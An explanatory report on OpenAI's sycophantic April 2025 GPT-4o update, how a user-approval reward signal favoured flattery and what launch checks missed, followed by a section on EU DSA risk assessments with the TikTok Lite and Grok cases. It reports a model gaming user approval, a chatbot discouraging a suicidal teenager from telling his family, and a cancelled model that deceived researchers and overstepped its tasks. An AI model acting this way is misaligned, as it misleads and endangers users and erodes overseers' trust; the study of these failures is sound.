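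The company therefore had to decide whether to act on good metrics or on the unease of some testers. It launched the update, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that the numbers mattered so much because the share of people who came back to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users excessively. The judgment that the model "felt off" was not quantified, and OpenAI had no rule for how much it should count against a rise in daily use.

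The sources differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team's discussion never reached the formal test results. But if the employees are right, the decision-makers had access to a more precise warning than OpenAI's account suggests.

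### How user approval can reward flattery

OpenAI updates its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

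An example with invented scores shows how this could go wrong. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever the main signal's weight is below two-thirds, so a developer could end up rewarding flattery here by adding a signal that is useful in most conversations.

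Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophancy as a model exploiting the quirks of the people who judge its answers instead of giving better ones. OpenAI tentatively concluded that the new thumbs signal and other changes, each beneficial when assessed alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made the problem worse in some cases. The *Times* reported more firmly that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes an experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs signal, so the signal is a likely but unproven cause.

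If the explanation is right, the A/B test was almost certain to miss the problem. It relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that helped train the model, so answers that won approval through flattery would do well in both training and the test. The test had poor construct validity as a measure of whether the update was good for people.

The maker of the CV assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose recruiters give each summary a thumbs up or down, and they prefer confident summaries that confirm their first impression. Training on those ratings would produce more such summaries, and a trial with recruiters would show that customers were pleased. Rejected applicants would have no way to rate the summaries.

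### Naming, measuring and acting

A harm can get past a launch process because nobody thought of it, because nobody tested for it, or because the company launched despite a warning. Taxonomies and tools such as AHA! help only with the first of these, and failure to think of sycophancy was not the main problem here. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and a researcher had described "sycophant models" in 2021.

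However, OpenAI had identified the hazard more clearly than the harm it could cause. It admitted that it had not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Some staff had seen the danger much earlier. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its technology responded to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the *Times* that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

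No test in OpenAI's launch process measured sycophancy. The company was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made this research part of the process. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI explained that it reviewed general behaviour less formally than the dangers it already tracked, such as help with weapons.

OpenAI also failed to act on a warning from testers, which was easier to dismiss because the company had no measurement of the problem. The warning was a reason to make one. OpenAI could have held the update for a few days, written a couple of hundred prompts containing bad plans or false beliefs, and counted how often each version agreed with them. Testers often dislike a change of tone, and a company that stopped every launch because someone felt uneasy would release very little, but this test would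 have required only a short delay.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give testers' judgement more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

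The tests came first. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, gave sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| The latest GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5's fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5's reasoning version | 0.040 |

In early A/B tests on real conversations, the fast version gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

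These are large improvements, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the score may have improved more than the behaviour. OpenAI also compared against the latest GPT-4o rather than the version it had withdrawn, so readers can't tell whether the new test would have caught the April update. They also can't tell what score would stop a launch.

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but could not pick up harmful patterns across a long conversation. A laboratory at MIT also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises, although it still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

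In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 again with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. It reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of what it wanted. It also added tests for emotional reliance and for signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI built these around cases its models were handling badly, so the error rates on these tests don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

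The best evidence that behaviour can now block a launch is from September 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dropped a model it planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat deception as a launch-blocking concern. But unauthorised actions are more alarming than flattery, so the cancellation doesn't show that OpenAI would hold back a flattering model that users loved.

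OpenAI also seems to document smaller updates more fully. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a separate safety card for an update to two models that were only weeks old. It includes two sets of mental health tests and a third set based on cases that users had flagged. However, sycophancy has become harder to follow. No heading in the first nine chapters of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card mentions it.

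Better tests help, but they don't remove a company's commercial reasons to prefer an agreeable chatbot. OpenAI still had those reasons after the update. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Experts had told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affected the whole industry and that fully addressing it would take deeper changes to how companies develop and train models.

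### Harm to users

The April update was in general use for less than a week, so it can't account for most of the harm people have since linked to ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine went to hospital and three died. A count of reported cases doesn't show how common these crises are, and some of them might have happened without the chatbot.

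One of the dead was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April, so most or all of those conversations came before the update. According to the *Times*, ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued in August, and OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (July 2026) reported that the case was going to a jury.

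OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure includes people who were ill before they used ChatGPT, so it is an estimate of how many vulnerable people the company serves, not how many it has harmed.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that eight American states filed on 14 October 2026, after Florida filed a similar one in June. The states allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety and released models without enough testing. They also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. These allegations concern ChatGPT in general. OpenAI has admitted that with the April update it valued users' approval too highly and misjudged a warning, but not that it intended to manipulate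 users.

### Whether gradual release is a better safeguard

OpenAI argues that its tests will never catch everything and that real use helps to reveal subtle problems, such as changes in tone. This argument is strongest for rare harms. Suppose an update raised the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania by a fifth, from 0.07% to 0.084%. In a trial with 10,000 people on each version, the company would expect about 7 cases with the old version and 8 with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a million people on each, it would expect 700 and 840, and the difference would be hard to miss.

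A developer could therefore release an update to a small share of users, watch for harm, and expand the release only if the results look good. If OpenAI had stopped at 1% of its weekly users, about 5 million people would have had access to the sycophantic version instead of 500 million. Their complaints would probably still have exposed the sycophancy.

The hazard was not hard to see, even though its consequences were rare. Flattery shows up in a single conversation, and the testers noticed it before launch. OpenAI's later test needed only a fixed set of messages. Large-scale monitoring can show what flattery does to people over months, but OpenAI did not need it to discover that the model flattered users.

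Companies also find only the problems they monitor for. OpenAI had tried the April update on a small group, and the results were encouraging because it measured approval and use. A larger trial with the same measures would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. At the time, its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or distress.

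Complaints are an unreliable way to detect this kind of harm, because the people most at risk may be delighted with the chatbot. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received emails from users who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. That month, researchers at OpenAI and MIT published a study that included 981 people who had used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though loneliness may lead to heavy use as well as result from it. The researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some of the researchers' colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and OpenAI set the idea aside for months.

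Gradual release also depends on having a safe version to return to. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which Altman had included among the updates that were "too sycophant-y and annoying". Returning to an earlier version would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. Comparing each update only with the one before it can hide a gradual increase in flattery. If five updates in a row each made flattering answers 3% more common, every comparison might look harmless, but the total increase would be 16%. A developer could detect this before any user tried the update by running the same prompts on every version and comparing the results with a fixed starting point.

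## The EU rule that large platforms assess risks before launching features

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, requires the largest online platforms in the EU to assess certain new features for risks to society before launching them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a platform that skips this assessment or does it badly. By contrast, company reviews like Microsoft's are voluntary, and OpenAI decided for itself how to check its April 2025 update and whether to launch it.

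### Which companies and which risks

The duty covers online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The Commission designates each service, and the duty starts four months after it notifies the company. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that adding those three services brought the total designated to 28. A change to ChatGPT like the April 2025 update could therefore need an assessment after those four months. The maker of the CV assistant would be exempt however many applicants its software ranked, because it sells to employers and doesn't run a platform.

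Article 34 of the final text published by the Council of the European Union requires companies to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks in the EU. These risks can come from the design of the service and its related systems, including algorithms, or from how people use it. Companies must do this at least once a year and before deploying features "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. The law lists four groups of risk. It includes no measures for them, so those in the right-hand column are illustrations.

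| Group | What it includes | Something a company could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Child sexual abuse material, illegal hate speech, sale of dangerous products | Illegal images seen per million views |
| Fundamental rights | Dignity, privacy, free expression, non-discrimination, children's rights, consumer protection | Lawful posts wrongly removed, by language |
| Civic life and security | Effects on public debate, elections and public security | Share of users shown a false voting date |
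| Health and well-being | Gender-based violence, public health, protection of minors, serious physical or mental harm | Hours that under-18s spend on the app after midnight |

For each risk, a company has to consider its recommendation algorithms, content moderation, advertising, terms of use and handling of data. It also has to consider deliberate manipulation, such as networks of fake accounts, and differences between regions and languages. Under the law's preamble, companies should test their assumptions with the groups most affected.

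Companies must consider the severity and probability of risks. The preamble suggests considering how many people a harm could affect, whether it is irreversible and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. But the law has no scale for severity or probability and no formula for combining them, and unlike in Canada, no score triggers particular duties. Suppose 20,000 of the billion images posted on a platform in a month show child abuse. Under the law's wording, one company could rate the risk very unlikely because the chance that any given image is abusive is 0.002%, while another could rate it certain because such images appear every month.

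The law does not define how large an impact has to be to count as critical, so the company that wants to launch a feature is the first to judge whether the feature needs an assessment.

### Mitigation, audits and fines

Article 35 requires companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they identify. It gives eleven examples, including redesigning a feature, changing an algorithm, checking users' ages and labelling deepfakes. Companies choose among them and must consider side effects, especially on free expression. They don't need the Commission's approval to launch, but they must send it their assessment.

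An independent auditor checks each company's compliance at least once a year, at the company's expense. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations, or why it won't and what it has done instead. The company must publish the results of its risk assessment and the audit within three months of receiving the auditor's report, though it can remove confidential information. The public may therefore not read about a feature's risks until long after its launch.

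The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach, and up to 1% for giving misleading information or withholding information. In urgent cases the Commission can order temporary measures, such as suspending a feature, before it has finished investigating. It can also close a case by making a company's promises legally binding.

### TikTok Lite's rewards

In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a separate version of its app, in France and Spain. Adults could earn points for watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends, and exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The most anyone could earn was €0.36 a day, according to Pedrazzoli (2024). The Commission feared that the programme would encourage addictive use, particularly among children, because it suspected that TikTok's age checks didn't work.

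The dispute moved quickly, as the Commission's announcements and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok* show:

| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 April | The Commission asked for TikTok's risk assessment within 24 hours, and TikTok missed the deadline |
| 22 April | The Commission opened proceedings, gave TikTok one more day to supply the assessment and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards |
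| 24 April | TikTok suspended them itself, on the last day it had to argue against a suspension |
| 5 August | The Commission made binding TikTok's promises to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that got round the withdrawal |

This was the first case the Commission closed under the DSA, 105 days after opening it, according to the Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024). TikTok did not concede that it had broken the law, ABC News reported in *TikTok agrees to withdraw rewards feature*. The settlement did not clarify what counts as a critical impact, which a contested decision might have done.

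The Commission could open its case against TikTok by showing that a risk assessment was missing, which is much easier than proving addiction. It didn't need a figure for how much longer the rewards kept people watching, and its announcements contain none. To justify a suspension, it also had to point to a risk of serious damage, and the release reprinted in CDE Almería's *European Commission initiates second formal procedure against TikTok* (2024) cites users' mental health. If TikTok had submitted a report that rated the danger as low, the Commission would have had to argue about the report's quality, which would probably have taken longer.

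TikTok could also give up the programme easily, because it had been running for a few weeks in two countries and neither the company nor its users depended on it. According to the Collingridge dilemma, a technology is easiest to change at this early stage. The rule still failed in its main purpose of having risks assessed before launch, since people were already using the rewards when the Commission asked about their risks.

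### Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Since 2024, Musk's social network X has used it to generate images and add context to posts, among other things. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could give Grok a photo of a real person and ask it to undress them or put them in a sexual pose. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children, from research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The Commission has referred more cautiously to content that "may amount to" such material.

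On 14 January 2026, the European Commission took note of X's promise to stop Grok from generating sexualised images of women and children, and said it would assess the changes carefully, according to Reuters' *EU will carefully assess X's promised changes to Grok, spokesperson says* (2026). Twelve days later, it opened a formal investigation into whether X had met two duties, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). X had to assess and reduce the risks from Grok's features, including illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to well-being. It also had to send the Commission a separate report on any Grok feature with a critical impact before deploying it.

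The Commission is also looking at X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts. According to the fuller release reprinted by IT-Online, the Commission had asked X about Grok the previous September, partly because of the chatbot's antisemitic posts. X had therefore known for months that the Commission was interested in Grok's risks.

Jones (2026), in *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok chatbot*, reported that when the investigation opened, X referred to its 14 January statement about restrictions on Grok's images. A Commission official said there were grounds to believe that X had made no separate assessment before deployment. Rankin (2026), in *EU launches inquiry into X over sexually explicit images*, reported that X had restricted the image tool in steps and that an official remained unconvinced. Later restrictions can reduce harm, but they don't show whether X assessed the tool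 before deploying it.

Vergnolle, who has studied all three of X's annual reports, found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok. Their sections on protecting minors dealt mostly with checking ages and limiting children's access to X, and one report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". At best, that rating applies to images that people upload, since the report didn't consider a tool that could make new ones. X may still have sent the Commission a separate report on Grok, but it would be odd to consider a feature risky enough for its own report and then leave it out of the annual one.

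Article 34 covers both a platform's service and the systems related to it. Vergnolle argues that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. X might argue that Grok is a separate product, and the Commission hasn't yet ruled on this. If the Commission accepted a narrower reading of Article 34, a platform could avoid assessing its riskiest features by having a sister company supply them.

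The investigation was still open in early December 2026, more than ten months after it began. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform. The Commission can order temporary measures if X makes no meaningful changes, but the pressure that ended TikTok's rewards in two days has not had a similar effect on X. Grok is central to Musk's plans for X, while TikTok could drop its rewards and keep the rest of the app.

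### Categories written by legislators

Politicians negotiated the DSA's four risk categories, whereas the categories in Google's and MIT's taxonomies came from publications and earlier lists. For the DSA, nobody had to show that two people would sort the same case the same way. A sexual deepfake of a teenage girl belongs in at least three of the four categories, as illegal content, a violation of her rights and harm to a minor. Overlap like this makes it hard to compare how many risks two companies report under each heading.

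The four groups also leave out lost jobs and damage to the environment, which other taxonomies include. *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* (Bernard, 2024) describes the list as non-exhaustive, so a company could add these harms, but it has little reason to. Harm outside the EU doesn't count. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that campaigners in the United States have sued xAI over dozens of gas turbines that power a data centre in Mississippi. Even if the court agrees that the turbines endanger local people's health, X would not have to include that in its assessment.

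Broad categories let the Commission respond to new harms because, as law professor Philipp Hacker told DW, the law addresses systemic risks rather than specific technologies. Grok's undressing function didn't exist in 2022, when the DSA was adopted, but the Commission could investigate it without an amendment to the law. A detailed list of risks written that year might have covered fake accounts but missed image generators.

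The drawback is that companies and regulators can disagree about almost everything else. DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* calls the concept of systemic risk "elusive". Even for disinformation, which is widely accepted as a systemic risk, *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* says scientists still disagree about how common it is and whether it changes people's political views or behaviour. A platform can count the false posts it removes, but that number doesn't show whether an election was fairer, and it could rise either because moderators work harder or because there are more false posts.

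### How companies filled the gap

Companies have had to turn the four groups into categories their staff can assess, and they have done it differently. Bernard read the first published reports for Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X. Meta had divided the law's list into seven risks and added an eighth, "deceptive and misleading". That addition was sensible, since fraud would otherwise be split between illegal content and consumer protection. But when each company chooses its own categories and scale, a "low" risk at X may not be comparable to a "low" risk at Facebook.

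Later reports haven't solved the problem. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law studied the three rounds of reports from 2023 to 2025 and identified five major gaps. According to EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*, the reports in their current form are unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups that includes the Center, so both want stricter enforcement. Still, a gap like X's silence about Grok would justify their doubts.

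The first annual overview by the Commission and national regulators was less critical. It found "massive risks" but considered the platforms' management of them generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*. The overview drew on data from the platforms, which weakens that conclusion. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) also found the overview's methods for identifying risks and mitigations lacking.

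The Commission has since begun to challenge the content of individual assessments. On 5 November 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its "For You" feed can draw people into "rabbit holes", for instance by showing more and more weight-loss videos to someone who has watched a few. TikTok disputes the finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

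A month later, the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which were seen billions of times in the EU. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it says Meta didn't properly assess the severity or probability of the risk, and paid too little attention to tactics such as AI-generated celebrities who recommend investments. Meta can still reply, and the Commission hasn't published a scale for judging Meta's estimate. If the final decision explains how the Commission made its own estimate, it could show companies what an adequate one looks like.

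### The AI Act's separate assessment

The EU's AI Act contains another duty, the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. It applies to organisations of any size that use certain high-risk AI systems. These organisations include public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using such a system, they must describe how they will use it, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then report the results to a regulator.

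Software that screens job applicants counts as high-risk. A public hospital that used the CV assistant would therefore need an assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same software would not. As in Canada, each organisation would assess only its own use. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

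### Whether the duty produces more than paperwork

Scam advertisements on Meta's platforms are the best evidence for the view that legal duties mainly produce documents. Meta identified the risk, but according to the Commission, the risk remained largely unchanged over the first four annual reports. Meta had complied, at least formally, with the duty to write reports, while people kept losing money. The Commission opened its proceedings in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary view.

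But reports like these are useful if someone with the power to impose a fine reads them, and those four became evidence against Meta. Without them, Meta could have argued that it hadn't known about the problem. They also gave the Commission a record of what Meta had promised each year, which it could compare with complaints from users and regulators.

TikTok Lite is the clearest case of a product change, but it is only one case and involved a minor feature. X restricted Grok's images before the Commission opened proceedings, but it also faced public outrage, so it is unclear how much the DSA contributed. The law may also have had effects that outsiders cannot see. For example, a product manager who expects to write a risk report might drop a feature during planning, and the published reports would not have to mention it.

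The first fine under the DSA, €120 million for X in December 2025, concerned misleading blue checkmarks, advertising records and researchers' access to data rather than risk assessments. X is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US government. It has meanwhile agreed to give researchers free access to public data, which could help them check its future risk reports. The European Commission accepted X's action plan and gave it six months from July 2026 to make the changes, even though the board of national regulators had considered the plan insufficient (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

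The EU has added a simpler rule for sexual deepfakes. A ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, and it doesn't depend on a company's estimate of severity or probability. Vergnolle questions whether new provisions are better than vigorous enforcement of existing ones. A ban is easier to apply to a use that almost nobody defends, but it can't replace risk assessment for a feature such as a video feed, which is harmless to most people and dangerous to some. For such features, the Commission could make risk assessments more useful by requiring companies to state in advance what they will measure after launch and what result would make them withdraw the feature.
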